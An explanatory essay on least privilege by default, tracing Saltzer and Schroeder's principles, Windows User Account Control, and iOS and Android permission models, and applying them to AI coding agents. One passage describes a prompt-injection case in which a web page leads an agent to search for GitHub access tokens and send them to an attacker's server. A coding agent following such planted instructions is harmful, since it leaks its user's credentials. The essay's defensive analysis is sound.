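# How operating systems moved to least privilege by default, and what that implies for AI agent tools

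## What least privilege means and what a default setting decides

Least privilege is the principle that a program or user should have only the access its task needs. For decades, a game, a word processor or an attachment from a stranger's email ran on a personal computer with all the access of the person who opened it, and often with control over the whole machine. Windows, phones and Macs each moved away from this, in different ways and with uneven success. The problem has now returned with coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on a programmer's computer, because their users often turn off the permission checks.

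### Three principles from 1975

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gives the classic statement of least privilege. It is a tutorial from a time when many people shared one large computer. Nobody knew how to build a big system without security flaws, so it offered eight design principles that tend to make flaws fewer and less serious. Three of them matter most here.

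Least privilege, one of Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles, means giving each program only the privileges it needs to do its job. The main argument for it is that a program that goes wrong can damage only what it can reach, whether the cause is an attack, an accident or a programming error. After a privilege is misused, investigators also need to examine only the few programs that held it. Saltzer and Schroeder compared the principle to the military's "need-to-know" rule.

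Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, which Saltzer and Schroeder credited to E. Glaser (1965), a designer starts from no access and lists the conditions that permit it, rather than starting from access and listing the exceptions. If someone forgets to list a permission, they soon hear about it because a legitimate user is refused and complains. If someone forgets to list a prohibition, the access goes through and possibly nobody ever notices. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* gives the example of a shop's emergency exit, which outsiders cannot enter and insiders may use only in an emergency.

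Psychological acceptability is the principle designers forget most easily. A protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly, and it should match their existing idea of what they want to protect. People who must translate that idea into a very different language of rules will make mistakes.

This last principle is in tension with the other two. Every refusal inconveniences the user, including the refusals that least privilege recommends, and a system that refuses too much protects its users only until they learn how to turn it off. Saltzer and Schroeder considered their principles most useful as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a designer who finds a violation should examine that part of the design more carefully.

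### Ambient authority

When someone uses a text editor to edit a letter, the editor needs that letter, its own settings, some fonts and perhaps a place for a temporary copy. On a traditional desktop system it can also open the user's tax return, diary and photographs, even though the user never chose to give it those files. This is because the operating system checks only whose account the program runs under.

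Security researchers use the term "ambient authority" for access that a program has merely because of who started it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines it as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares it to a world with doors but no keys, where a door opens by itself for anyone allowed through. File permissions work this way in Unix, the family of operating systems from which macOS and Linux descend. A program names a file without presenting a credential, and the request succeeds or fails.

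In the same year, Miller and Shapiro's *Paradigm Regained* used the card game Solitaire to show how much more authority programs get than they need. Solitaire has to draw in its window, receive clicks and perhaps save a game. It could also search the player's email and sell the interesting parts without breaking any of the system's rules. The paper attributes the problem to the specifications of Windows, Macintosh, Unix and PalmOS rather than to a bug in the usual sense, since all four systems were working as specified.

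They also used two Unix commands that each copy a file to show that the excess authority is avoidable. In `cp foo.txt bar.txt`, the user passes two file names to `cp`. Because the names are only text, `cp` must open the files itself, so it needs the power to open any file the user might name. In `cat < foo.txt > bar.txt`, the command shell opens both files and passes them to `cat`. Although `cat` still runs with all of the user's authority, the copy would succeed even if `cat` could use only those two open files.

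The second command also lets the user grant access by picking a file, so the system doesn't have to interrupt with a dialog whose answer is obvious. A graphical program can work the same way if the operating system draws the "open file" window and passes the program only the file the user chose.

Miller and colleagues gave a fairly mundane reason why ordinary systems did not go this way. Most systems attach to each file a list of who may use it, and somebody has to keep those lists current. Administrators can enumerate people and reason about them, but running programs start and stop by the minute. So the lists name user accounts, and the account is the smallest unit a rule can cover. In 2003, Miller and colleagues knew of no such system that treated individual running programs separately.

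Miller and Shapiro distinguished permission, meaning what a program may do directly, from authority, which also includes what it can bring about through other programs. If Alice may read a file and is willing to send Bob copies, Bob has the authority to read it but not the permission. They thought it unclear which of the two the 1975 principle of least privilege should minimise. The two can differ greatly. An editor with no network access that may open the web browser at any address can still leak a stolen password by including it in the address, which the browser then sends.

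### Two boundaries that people confuse

Protection on a personal computer can run along two different lines.

One boundary separates the user from the system. A standard user account, unlike an administrator account, cannot change the system as a whole. Microsoft says administrator rights let a person read and modify any part of the operating system, including other users' data. Without those rights, malicious software cannot change the system's security settings. Russinovich's *Inside Windows 7 User Account Control* adds that on a shared family computer, standard accounts protect each person's account from changes made by the others.

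The other boundary separates programs that the same person runs. Operating systems usually enforce it with a sandbox, which limits the files, devices and network addresses a program can reach.

Suppose Ana keeps family photographs on her laptop and installs a slideshow program that secretly uploads them to a stranger. If she runs everything as an administrator, the program can also disable her antivirus software and read her husband's files. If she uses a standard account, the program can't do either of those things, but it can still upload the photographs. It runs with Ana's permissions, and a standard user is allowed to send her own files to a server.

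Microsoft's own specialists acknowledged this. In *The Long-Term Impact of User Account Control*, Johansson wrote that the new account protections in Windows would not stop the theft of personal data, because any program a user runs can read what the user can read. Russinovich noted that malicious software with only standard rights can start itself whenever the user logs on, steal or delete all of the user's data, or add the machine to a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. A 2013 xkcd web comic, transcribed in explain xkcd's *1200: Authorization*, describes the same situation: a thief who takes a laptop while its owner is logged in can read the email, take the money and impersonate the owner to friends, but cannot install drivers.

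A sandbox that excludes the photo folder would have saved Ana's pictures, whichever kind of account she had. The system boundary is still useful because it keeps the antivirus software running and her husband's files private. But on a laptop with one owner, the owner's files are usually the part that nobody can reinstall.

How much a sandbox protects depends on what its policy allows. *Living dangerously with Claude* (Willison, 2025) includes a short sample policy for the Mac. It starts by denying everything, as fail-safe defaults recommend. Then it allows the sandboxed program to start other processes, read files anywhere, and connect to one port on the same computer, where a relay program controls which websites the sandboxed program can contact. Under this policy, Ana's slideshow program could still read every photograph, but it couldn't upload them to the stranger's address if the relay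 blocked it. Willison, a software developer, considers controlling file access the easy part of sandboxing and controlling network access the hard part.

### Default, option, mandate

A default is the setting that applies when nobody has made a choice. An option is a setting that somebody can choose, and a mandate is one that the user cannot change. The same mechanism can be all three for different people. User Account Control, the set of Windows features that runs programs as a standard user until someone approves more privileges, was on by default in Windows 7. The lowest position on its settings slider, which Russinovich describes, turned it off. In companies, standard accounts let the IT department set policies that employees could not override, so an option for the department became a mandate for employees.

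An optional setting affects only the people who know about it and can put up with it. Windows XP already had standard accounts, but Johansson found using one "extremely painful". A frequent traveller, for example, could not even change the time zone. A default also affects people who never open the settings, and it gives software makers a reason to change their programs. Once most customers' machines withhold administrator rights, a program that needs those rights annoys most of its customers until its maker fixes it. A mandate also binds people who would have refused the setting, and leaves them no way out when the rule is wrong.

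The company that designs a system does not always set its default. Johansson complained about retailers that sold Windows Vista computers with User Account Control already disabled. For people who bought those computers, the default was off, whatever Microsoft had intended.

The word "default" also has two senses that are easy to confuse. Saltzer and Schroeder's fail-safe default determines what happens to a request that no rule covers, while a product's default setting determines whether the whole mechanism is on. A maker can get one right and the other wrong. A sandbox that is on from the first day but blocks only a list of known bad addresses lets every unlisted address through, and a strict sandbox that ships switched off protects only the people who turn it on.

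### Prompts, coding agents and bypass mode

A permission prompt is a dialog that asks a person to allow or refuse one access or action. Designers resort to prompts because no fixed list of rules can cover everything a program will legitimately need. Prompts can guard either boundary. Windows asks before a program gets administrator rights, and a phone asks before an app sees the photo library. Prompts interrupt people, who may know little about what the program is doing, and leave the decision to them. Many prompts therefore offer an "always allow" button, which makes them bearable but keeps the permission in force after the reason for it has gone. Complete mediation, another of the 1975 principles, requires a check on every access, and Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism towards any scheme that, like "always allow", remembers the result of an earlier check.

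A coding agent is a language model with software that lets it edit files and run commands. Asked to repair a failing test, it reads the code, changes a line, runs the test, reads the error and tries again. If it runs under the programmer's own account with no further limits, it has the same ambient authority as the text editor. Unlike the editor, however, it reads text and its next action depends on what that text says, so an attacker can plant instructions in a web page or a file. Willison named this attack prompt injection. In one of his examples, from the security researcher Johann Rehberger, a web page asks for help with "debugging", and an agent that reads it can end up searching the computer's settings for access tokens to the code-hosting site GitHub and sending them to the attacker's server.

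This is a new form of an old problem, the "confused deputy". Miller and colleagues use this established term for a program that holds authority from several sources and that somebody manipulates into misusing it. In the classic story, the deputy is a compiler (a program that translates source code) with permission to write to a billing file. A user who lacks that permission tells the compiler to put its output there, and the compiler does, destroying the bills.

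In bypass mode, popularly called "yolo mode", an agent acts without permission prompts. Willison argued both for and against it in the same talk. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needed constant attention and an approval every few steps. In bypass mode, it felt to him like a different product. He left it to get a text-recognition model working on awkward hardware and had breakfast in the meantime. The job took 40 minutes and three further instructions. An agent in bypass mode can still be sandboxed. Willison ran this job inside a container, an isolated environment on the machine, and advised letting agents run without prompts only within such limits.

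### What the evidence can show

Whether a default changes anything is an empirical question, and some kinds of evidence are much stronger than others. Platform histories record what a company changed, when, and what reasons it gave. They are weak evidence about causes, because a new version of Windows or Android changes many things at once. Measurements, such as a count of the programs that still request administrator rights, show how much behaviour shifted and when. However, often only the company whose design is being judged can do the count, and fewer requests do not necessarily mean less harm.

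Experiments are better for establishing cause, because if researchers assign people at random to different prompts, they can attribute a difference in the answers to the prompt. But experiments are less realistic, since people may click differently when the files at risk are not their own. Comparing platforms, including failures, helps avoid reporting only successes, but there are few platforms to compare and they differ in many respects besides their defaults. Incident reports prove that a particular failure can happen and often show exactly how. They cannot be used to measure how often it happens, because hardly anyone reports the times when an agent had full access and deleted nothing.

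## Windows: from administrator accounts for everyone to User Account Control

### How everyone became an administrator

Windows 95, 98 and Me, which ran most home computers around 2000, had no standard accounts, so any user or program could change anything. Microsoft's business line, Windows NT, had offered standard accounts from its first version, and Windows XP brought them to home users in 2001. But people who created accounts while installing XP got administrator accounts with no password, as The Register's *WinXP* (2001) reported from Microsoft's support pages.

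Brooks, in *Are Your Windows Ajar?*, attributed this to Microsoft's wish to hide the complexity of proper security from its customers, but existing software was probably the bigger reason. Within weeks of XP's launch, The Register found home users filling Microsoft's newsgroups with questions about games and music programs that required administrator rights. One game was apparently Microsoft's own Age of Empires II. Microsoft blamed programs written for older versions of Windows and advised people to log on as an administrator to play. Sony's *What are user privileges and the usage for Windows® XP Home?* gave customers much the same advice about older programs. The music player Winamp needed to write to its own program folder, which standard users did not have permission to do. OSNews argued that Microsoft could not simply make the limited account the default because home users expect software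 to "just work".

Most of these programs didn't need the administrator rights they demanded. According to Russinovich, in *Inside Windows Vista User Account Control*, many stored a user's data in system-wide folders. A standard account can't write there, but almost everyone was an administrator, so the mistake caused no visible harm and developers had no reason to fix it. Other programs checked whether the user was an administrator and refused to run if not. Saltzer and Schroeder had expected complaints to reveal missing permissions quickly, but the typical XP user wasn't missing any.

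Windows had the same fault. XP required administrator rights to change the time zone, just as it did to change the clock. The clock matters for security because some login protocols depend on it, while the time zone affects only how the time appears on screen. Some companies had moved their staff to standard accounts but, Russinovich wrote, kept travelling employees as administrators only so that they could change the time zone. Other companies made everyone an administrator. Microsoft's *Understanding and Configuring User Account Control in Windows Vista* lists their reasons. Among them, some companies used custom web applications that needed components a standard user could not install, and some believed that employees who installed their own software would call the help desk less.

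### How many people ran as administrators

During the Vista years, Johansson wrote that over 90% of Windows users, at work as well as at home, ran with administrative privileges. He did not say where the number came from.

In *User Account Control*, Fathi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of the core of Windows, reported that 75% of machines had a single account with full administrator privileges. His data covered January to June 2008 and excluded servers, and he applied the figure to computers outside companies and without parental controls. Microsoft's follow-up post, *User Account Control (UAC)*, repeated the 75% without limiting it to those computers.

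A family computer with two administrator accounts would count toward Johansson's figure but not Fathi's, so the two numbers can't show a decline. The 75% also doesn't measure how many programs ran with administrator rights, because Windows Vista was on sale by then and no longer gave an administrator's programs those rights automatically.

### The worms and the 2002 security drive

The pressure for change came largely from worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. Microsoft's *The Ten Year Milestone of Trustworthy Computing and Privacy* names Code Red, Nimda and "I Love You" as the attacks that led Bill Gates to write to all employees on 15 January 2002. He wrote that when features and security conflict, "we need to choose security". He cited a change to the email program Outlook as a good example, but the news outlet The Register pointed out that Microsoft had made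 that change only after years of public humiliation.

Microsoft did spend money on Trustworthy Computing. Redmondmag's *Gates Urges Trustworthy Computing in Memo* (2002) relayed a newspaper report that work on new operating system software would stop for all of February. In CODE Magazine's *Interview with Microsoft's Steve Lipner*, Lipner, one of the organisers, described filling a conference room of about 950 seats ten times to train everyone who contributed to Windows. MCPmag's *Microsoft Exec Trustworthy Computing More than a Slogan* (2002) reported that about 8,500 employees did at least 1,400 years of work in two months. A Microsoft finance executive estimated the cost at $100 million, which Lipner thought was probably too low.

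More worms followed, including Slammer and Blaster in 2003 and Sasser in 2004. Standard accounts would have done little against these worms or Code Red, because all four attacked background services that run whether or not anybody is logged in. "I Love You" was different because it arrived as an email attachment and ran with the rights of whoever opened it. So the worms are a better explanation for Microsoft giving security more money and authority than for its move to standard accounts.

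The argument for standard accounts was that they limit what malicious software can do once somebody has started it. *Using a Least-Privileged User Account*, which Merrifield wrote at Microsoft before Vista, gives the example of a program that uses its victim's administrator rights to install a keystroke recorder. Merrifield promised that in the next version of Windows almost everyone could do their daily work without those rights, and that most older programs would not need patches.

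### How User Account Control works

Vista reached consumers in January 2007 with User Account Control (UAC) on by default. The first account on a new machine was still an administrator account, but later ones were standard.

When someone logs on, Windows creates an access token, a record of the person's account, groups and privileges. Programs carry a copy, and Windows compares it with the list of permitted users on each file they try to open. For an administrator, Vista creates two tokens. One has full rights. From the other, Vista removes all but five minor privileges, such as shutting down the computer or changing the time zone, and marks the membership of the Administrators group so that it can only count against the user. (Deleting the membership would have opened a hole. If a file bars administrators but admits another group the person belongs to, the weaker token would have got in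 where the full one could not.)

Vista then starts the desktop with the weaker token. Each program inherits the token of the program that started it, so everything the administrator opens from the desktop runs with standard rights.

A program that needs more rights usually declares this in its manifest, a small file that accompanies the program. Notepad's manifest specifies only the rights of whatever launched it. The registry editor's manifest specifies the highest rights available to its user, and a program that cannot work without administrator rights can require them. Old installers have no such declaration, so Vista identifies likely installers by clues such as "setup", "install" or "update" in the program's name.

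When a program requests administrator rights, Windows switches to the "secure desktop", a separate desktop that belongs to the system, and shows a prompt over a dimmed screenshot of the user's screen. The user's other programs can't reach this desktop, so they can't, for example, cover the publisher's name with a false one. An administrator only has to click Continue. A standard user needs an administrator, such as a parent, to enter a password. If the request is approved, Windows starts that program with the full token; otherwise, the request fails.

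Ordinary and elevated programs then run under the same account, so account-based permissions can't separate them. Vista therefore added integrity levels, with ordinary programs running at medium and elevated ones at high. A program cannot change anything at a higher level, even if the object's permissions would allow it, and it cannot read a higher-level program's memory or send it fake mouse clicks. Internet Explorer ran at low, so malicious code that took over the browser could not alter the user's settings. The code could still read the user's documents, because the default rule for files restricts only writing.

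### An old program tries to write to a system folder

Suppose Ana has a game from the Windows 98 era that keeps its settings in `C:\Windows\Application.ini`, the file Russinovich used as his example. This worked on XP, where she was an administrator. On Vista, the game runs with standard rights, which do not let it write to the Windows folder.

A newer program would get an error at this point. But Vista treats the game as an older program because it is 32-bit, runs without administrator rights and has no manifest written for Vista. A driver that watches file operations redirects the write to `C:\Users\Ana\AppData\Local\VirtualStore\Windows\Application.ini`, which Ana is allowed to change, and the game gets the usual success result. When the game next reads its settings, Windows looks for Ana's private copy first and uses the original location only if there isn't one.

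Microsoft called this virtualization and also applied it to much of the registry, the central database where Windows and its programs keep settings. For programs that only checked whether the user was an administrator, a simpler compatibility fix returned a false "yes".

Redirection doesn't fix every program. Each user gets a separate copy of the file, so if Ana's game kept a family table of high scores there, each person would now see only their own scores. Windows also doesn't redirect changes to executable files, so a game that updates itself by replacing its own code fails.

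Microsoft described redirection as a short-term fix and designed it to fall out of use. It does not cover 64-bit programs, and it is turned off for any program whose manifest states the rights that program needs. A developer who updated a program for Vista therefore had to store its settings in the right place.

### The stated purpose

Johansson wrote that although the prompts were the most visible part of UAC, its primary purpose was to get more people running as standard users. In theory, he wrote, this would force developers to write programs that worked for standard users. Those programs would cause fewer prompts, and people who saw fewer prompts might read them.

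This explains why Vista kept the first account as an administrator account but, with UAC on, started its programs with standard rights. Russinovich argued that if people had to switch to an administrator account to install something, most would never switch back, and developers would go on writing for administrators. Under UAC, developers had to plan for standard rights even when the user was an administrator. By the same reasoning, Vista removed the special permissions of the Power Users group, an XP account type between standard and administrator that could install programs and write to some system areas. The group had kept old programs running without giving anyone a reason to fix them.

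Published accounts of UAC's purpose differ somewhat. Fathi wrote that UAC was really about telling people before a program changed the system, and he listed incompatible software as one of two problems it addressed.

David Cross, a Microsoft manager who had worked on UAC, told the RSA security conference in April 2008 that "the reason we put UAC into the platform was to annoy users" (CRN, *Microsoft Exec*, 2008). He said he was serious, and that changing the behaviour of software makers had taken "a heavy hammer". A second news report, which Smith forwarded to a security mailing list the next day (*Microsoft*, 2008), includes the same remark and explains the strategy. Insecure programs would trigger prompts, the prompts would put people off using those programs, and their makers would have to respond.

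Crispin Cowan, also of Microsoft, later told a security conference that UAC's job was to "spank programs" that used administrator rights needlessly. Computerworld's *Microsoft* reports that someone in the audience accepted that UAC had affected software makers but wondered whether that had really been the goal. Changing developers' habits was certainly an early aim, since Russinovich had stated it in June 2007, months after Vista's launch. It is harder to establish that Microsoft deliberately annoyed users to achieve it, and Johansson denied that anyone had set out to build the most annoying feature in the history of Windows. By Microsoft's count, the number of programs that caused prompts did fall sharply.

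### The reaction

The idea had supporters before Vista shipped. Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Vista's Endless Security Warnings* quotes the technology writer Paul Thurrott, who thought Microsoft should have adopted such a model years earlier, as Linux and Mac OS X had. The problem was the number of warnings. In a comment that Fathi published, one user complained about constantly having to confirm instructions they had just given the computer. A program downloaded with Internet Explorer often triggered two prompts in a row, first from the browser and then from UAC.

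Apple made a television commercial about UAC's prompts, in which a bodyguard stands behind the man who plays the PC and keeps interrupting him to ask "cancel or allow?" Programmers shared instructions for turning UAC off. Coding Horror's *Windows Vista*, a post on a popular programming blog, told readers to type "UAC" into the Control Panel's search box and take the first result. The post also proposed that Microsoft give new users standard accounts and stop prompting administrators. Some retailers switched UAC off before selling the computer, as Johansson complained.

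Most people nevertheless seem to have left UAC on. Cross cited internal Microsoft research that found 88% of Vista users had it enabled. That figure comes from Microsoft, whose design was being criticized, and users can leave UAC on but approve its prompts without much thought. Microsoft's data also showed that home users with administrator accounts approved about nine in ten prompts.

### The quieter default in Windows 7

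Windows 7 replaced Vista's on-off choice with a four-position slider. The top position kept Vista's behaviour and the bottom one turned UAC off. The new default, second from the top, prompted users when other companies' programs requested administrator rights, but usually not when Windows's own tools did. The third position worked the same way, except that the prompt appeared on the ordinary desktop.

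Microsoft tested the new default before choosing it. DeVaan's *Update on UAC* describes a test in which one group of ordinary users ran an early version with the old setting and another ran it with the new one. People became irritated when they saw more than two prompts in a session, meaning a day or the time the computer was on, whichever was shorter. That happened in 1 session in 6.7 with the old setting and 1 in 24 with the new one. The groups did not differ meaningfully in how often malicious software got onto their machines. But DeVaan did not say how many people took part, and infections are rare enough that a small test could easily miss a difference.

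"Auto-elevation" lets Windows grant some programs administrator rights without asking the user. An ordinary program qualifies only if it carries the Windows signature, sits in a folder that standard users can't modify and requests auto-elevation in its manifest. Microsoft deliberately excluded the command prompt because it can run any script, so outside developers could have used it to give their own programs administrator rights without realizing it.

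Since the Vista beta, users had also been asking for their own list of trusted programs that could skip the prompt. Microsoft refused, to keep pressure on developers, even though this made things worse for some users. Russinovich conceded that the prompts were aggravating and that some programs might have a legitimate need, but he expected developers to abuse such a list. An installer already gets administrator rights once, so it could add its own program to the list, and the developer would never have to fix the program to run without those rights.

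The quieter default soon caused a dispute because, in the beta, a script could switch UAC off by sending keystrokes to the settings window without triggering a prompt. DeVaan replied that this was not a vulnerability, since malicious software would already have to be running. Readers answered that they wanted only one more prompt, for changes to UAC itself. One compared it to letting a child's friend take a drink from the fridge but not remove the lock from the bedroom door. Microsoft gave in within days and added the prompt.

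### Why UAC was not a security boundary

DeVaan's reply relied on a position Microsoft had held since before Vista's launch, that UAC's elevation prompt was a convenience and not a security boundary. Russinovich explained that a security boundary is a line that nothing may cross unless a security policy allows it. The separation between two people's accounts is one example. Microsoft did not promise that the elevation prompt would stop malicious software, and Johansson noted that the company did not treat bypasses of the prompt as security breaches.

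The designers originally wanted a real security boundary but gave it up for usability and compatibility. Suppose Ana downloads an unsigned installer called Setup.exe. Malware already running in her account waits until she opens it, then swaps in its own Setup.exe, and the prompt looks identical. Even with a legitimate installer, the prompt identifies only the main program, not the other code that program will load.

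Elevated programs also share the user's settings with ordinary ones, because people expect an extension they have installed to work in both. A malicious extension can therefore register itself without administrator rights and then load inside an elevated program that opens a file window. Separating the settings would have prevented this but broken a lot of software.

Russinovich advised anyone who wanted a true boundary to use a standard account every day and switch to a separate administrator account when necessary. Microsoft described UAC less consistently than its engineers did. Johansson pointed out that the company's Vista security guide presented UAC as the main defence against malicious software, and Russinovich admitted that the prompt "looks and smells like a security feature".

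### Administrator protection

Microsoft returned to the abandoned goal in Windows 11. *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) describes a feature that stops ordinary and elevated programs from sharing settings. When a user approves an elevation, Windows runs the program under a hidden administrator account with its own files and settings. It creates the full token at that moment and discards it when the program ends. Microsoft recommends using the feature with Windows Hello, its sign-in system, so that users approve elevations with a face, fingerprint or PIN instead of clicking a button. The feature also removes auto-elevation, which undoes the compromise of Windows 7 but means more prompts.

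The compatibility problems that had deterred the Vista team also returned. If someone sets Notepad to a dark theme, an elevated Notepad stays light because it runs under a different account. Elevated programs save documents in the hidden account's folders by default. Microsoft does not support running its own programming tool, Visual Studio, elevated under the new scheme. It also advises against using the scheme on machines that need Hyper-V or the Windows Subsystem for Linux, which run other operating systems inside Windows.

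In May 2025 Microsoft called this feature a "new security boundary" and said it aimed to turn it on by default "very soon". It included the feature in an optional Windows update in October 2025, then withdrew it because of a reliability problem, according to an editor's note from January 2026. As late as April 2026, Microsoft still promised a security boundary in its documentation and said it would fix any reported security bugs.

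The feature began to reach users again with an update in August. The notes, Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026), state that it is off by default and "not classified as a formal security boundary", and give no reason for the change. The two ways they list to turn it on are both mainly tools for company IT departments. The design may still make attacks harder, since the hidden account removes the shared settings that many of them relied on. But few home users will ever have it, and software makers have little reason to adapt to a setting that hardly any of their customers use. (The same update introduced containers for coding agents.)

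### Prompts like a phone's

All of this concerns the boundary between the user and the system, but in February 2026 Microsoft announced a plan that also covers the boundary between programs. *Strengthening Windows trust and security through User Transparency and Consent* (2026) describes its two parts. Under Windows Baseline Security Mode, Windows will by default run only properly signed programs, services and drivers, though users and IT departments can make exceptions. Under User Transparency and Consent, Windows will ask before a program uses the camera, the microphone or the user's files, or tries to install other software, "just like on your smartphone". Microsoft promised to introduce the changes in phases but gave no dates.

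By the end of October 2026, a small part of this had reached public testing. Until then, traditional desktop programs had shared one switch for each device, such as the webcam. Windows Central's *Windows 11 is finally fixing a major desktop app privacy flaw* explains that to use a webcam in Chrome, people had to let other desktop programs use it too. In August, testers found separate switches for each program hidden in an experimental version. Huculak (2026), in *Windows 11 gets a welcome privacy upgrade*, reported them in a beta version on 30 October, for location as well as camera and microphone. A program that has never used one of these must now ask the first time, while programs that already had access keep it.

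The switches do part of what the February plan describes, though Huculak does not connect the two. The beta's new controls do not cover files. In this version, Ana's slideshow program would need her permission to turn on her webcam, but it could still copy her photographs without asking.

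## Phones: app sandboxes and permission requests

On a phone, Ana's slideshow app would start with access to its own files and little else, and would have to ask the operating system for the rest. Apple opened its App Store in July 2008, and the first Android phone went on sale that October. Both systems confined apps from the beginning, but the limits took years to cover photos and address books properly.

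### How the two systems confine an app

When a user installs an iPhone app, iOS randomly assigns it a private directory called a container. According to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*, the app can't read other apps' files or change the device, and it can reach anything outside its container only through services iOS provides. Some of these services also require an entitlement, a signed declaration in the app of a capability the system will allow it. The signature prevents anyone from adding a capability later.

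Signing also determines whether an app runs, because iOS accepts only code whose signature traces back to Apple. Most people can install apps only from Apple's store, where Apple reviews each app and update before release.

iOS has no counterpart to the UAC prompt. The operating system is stored on a read-only part of the phone's storage, and apps have no way to raise their own privileges, so no app can ask Ana for control of the whole phone.

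Android gets a similar result from an older mechanism, the user IDs that Unix-like systems give people to keep their files apart. Miller and colleagues had explained in 2003 why such systems could not distinguish between programs run by the same person. Android gives every app its own user ID, so two apps on Ana's phone are like two people with accounts on the same computer, and neither can read the other's private files. The Android Open Source Project's *Application Sandbox* explains that the kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces this separation, so it applies whatever programming language a developer uses.

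The original scheme let an app mark its own files as readable by everyone, and email apps and others leaked data this way. In 2018, Android 9 stopped this for apps built for that version or later by giving each one a separate set of rules that the app cannot loosen.

### One app and the address book

Suppose Ana installs a messaging app that offers to find which of her friends already use it.

On an iPhone, the messaging app must include a sentence explaining why it needs Ana's contacts. iOS shows her that sentence in a permission prompt the first time the app requests them. Since iOS 18, released in 2024, the prompt has had two steps, according to WWDC Notes' *What's new in privacy* (2024), a summary of an Apple talk. Ana first decides whether to share contacts at all, then whether to share all of them or only the ones she picks. iOS saves her answer and returns it to the app on later requests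 without showing the prompt again. If she refused, she has to open the Settings app to change her answer, so the messaging app can't pressure her by repeating the iOS permission prompt.

If a user has shared only some of her contacts, the app can add a system button to its search box. When she searches for Ben, whose entry she has not shared, his name appears on the button, and tapping it gives the app access to his entry. Apple's *ContactAccessButton* describes this as a way to add people while the app keeps its limited access.

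On Android, a separate system component manages the contacts database. The app must list the `READ_CONTACTS` permission in its manifest and request it when Ana first uses the feature. If she agrees, Android records the permission for that app, and the component checks for it whenever the app queries the database. Since Android 11 (2020), the system stops showing the prompt once she has refused twice.

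Both prompts control what an app can read, but neither system shows a prompt before an ordinary app connects to the internet. Once Ana's messaging app has read her contacts, it can upload them to any server. Phones mostly lack network control, which Willison considers the harder half of sandboxing.

### Why there was so little resistance

In 2008 there were no iPhone or Android apps to break, and developers wrote their first ones for the sandbox. The phone systems therefore didn't need a workaround like Vista's file redirection, which existed because thousands of Windows programs expected to be able to write anywhere.

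Android users could always install apps from other stores or directly from the web (sideloading) after changing a setting. Those apps ran in the same sandbox as apps from Google's store, and developers still wrote them. Developers' acceptance of sandboxing therefore doesn't seem to depend on control like Apple's over the only official store, which left developers who disliked the rules with nowhere else to go. The iPhone has been similar in the European Union since March 2024, when a law forced Apple to allow other stores there. Apps from those stores still run in Apple's sandbox, and Apple still checks and signs them.

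So the absence of older software explains why phones restricted apps from the start better than control of the store does. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers only two systems that launched within months of each other, and phone buyers may also have expected less freedom than computer owners. Control of the store mattered a great deal later, when Apple and Google wanted to tighten rules for apps that already existed.

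### The address-book controversy of 2012

Early versions of iOS required the user's permission before an app could use the phone's location, but let any app read the address book. In February 2012, the developer Arun Thampi discovered that Path, a social network, was uploading its users' entire address books to its servers. Path apologised and deleted the data. Two members of the US Congress wrote to Apple about it. Apple replied that collecting contacts without permission already violated its guidelines, and that a future version of iOS would require the user's approval.

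Path had therefore passed Apple's review while breaking its rules. Reviewers can try out an app but may not notice everything it sends to a server. When iOS 6 arrived that September, the system itself asked before an app could read contacts, calendars, reminders or photographs. The prompts also covered apps people had already installed.

### From a list at installation to runtime permissions

From the beginning, Android showed users a list of everything an app could access, including their contacts, before they installed it. They had to accept the whole list or do without the app, so they could not install a messaging app that requested their contacts without granting that access.

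Android 6.0, released in October 2015, replaced this list with runtime permissions, which an app requests when it first needs them. Ana could now refuse and still send messages, or agree and withdraw the permission later. The change covered only permissions that Google considered sensitive. Android still granted others, including internet access, automatically at installation.

By 2015, however, many older Android apps assumed that they had every permission on their list and might crash if one was missing. Google exempted them using the target API level, a number in the manifest that identifies the version of Android the developer built the app for. On a phone with Android 6.0, an app that declared level 23, the level for that version, had to ask for permissions, while an app that declared level 22, for Android 5.1, still got everything at installation. If Ana then withdrew the older app's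 access to her contacts in the settings, Android gave it an empty address book instead of an error, much as Vista reported successful writes to old programs.

The exemption kept old apps working but gave Android developers a reason not to raise their apps' target level. Raising it meant giving up guaranteed access to the user's data, whereas a Vista developer who updated a manifest gave up a compatibility aid. Some Android developers left the target level unchanged to keep that access.

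Google ended this with a rule for its store, announced in December 2017. New apps on Google Play had to target at least Android 8.0 from August 2018, and updates to existing apps had to do so from November 2018. This made runtime permissions mandatory for every maintained app on Google Play, three years after Android introduced them. Google has raised the minimum version each year since. Apps that nobody updated were exempt until Google began hiding them from new users with newer phones, under a rule it announced in 2022.

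These deadlines closed the exemption inside the store three years after Android 6.0, but they did not apply to apps from outside it, or in mainland China, where Google Play does not operate. Some malicious apps from the web continued to declare level 22 to avoid the prompts. In 2023, eight years after Android 6.0, Android 14 blocked the installation of apps built for versions before 6.0, whatever their source. Apps already on a phone continued to run, and developers could still install old ones from a computer.

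### The same sequence with files

The phone kept photographs, downloads and many apps' documents in a shared storage area, and an app with the storage permission could read all of them. If Ana granted an app that permission so it could attach one picture, it could also read her downloaded bank statements.

Android 10, released in September 2019, introduced "scoped storage" to end this. An app can use its own files freely. With permission, it can reach other apps' photos, videos and music through a system catalogue. For PDFs and other documents, it has to open the system's file picker and let the user choose.

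The change broke apps that relied on browsing folders directly, so Google again exempted older ones. The Android Open Source Project's documentation describes a manifest setting, `requestLegacyExternalStorage`, that kept the old behaviour. It was on by default for apps that targeted Android 9 or earlier and off for apps that targeted Android 10, though developers could temporarily turn it on. Android 11 ignored the setting in apps that targeted Android 11, and Google Play required new apps to target Android 11 from August 2021 and updates to do so from November 2021. Developers of file managers, backup programs and a few other kinds of app could apply to Google for access to all files.

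The second exemption lasted about two years, a year less than the first. By then, developers knew that Google Play would raise the required level every year, so they could predict when an exemption would run out.

### Granting less than the whole collection

A runtime permission can still cover far more than the task needs. An app that needs one friend's telephone number may ask for the whole address book, and a user who agrees would expose everyone in it.

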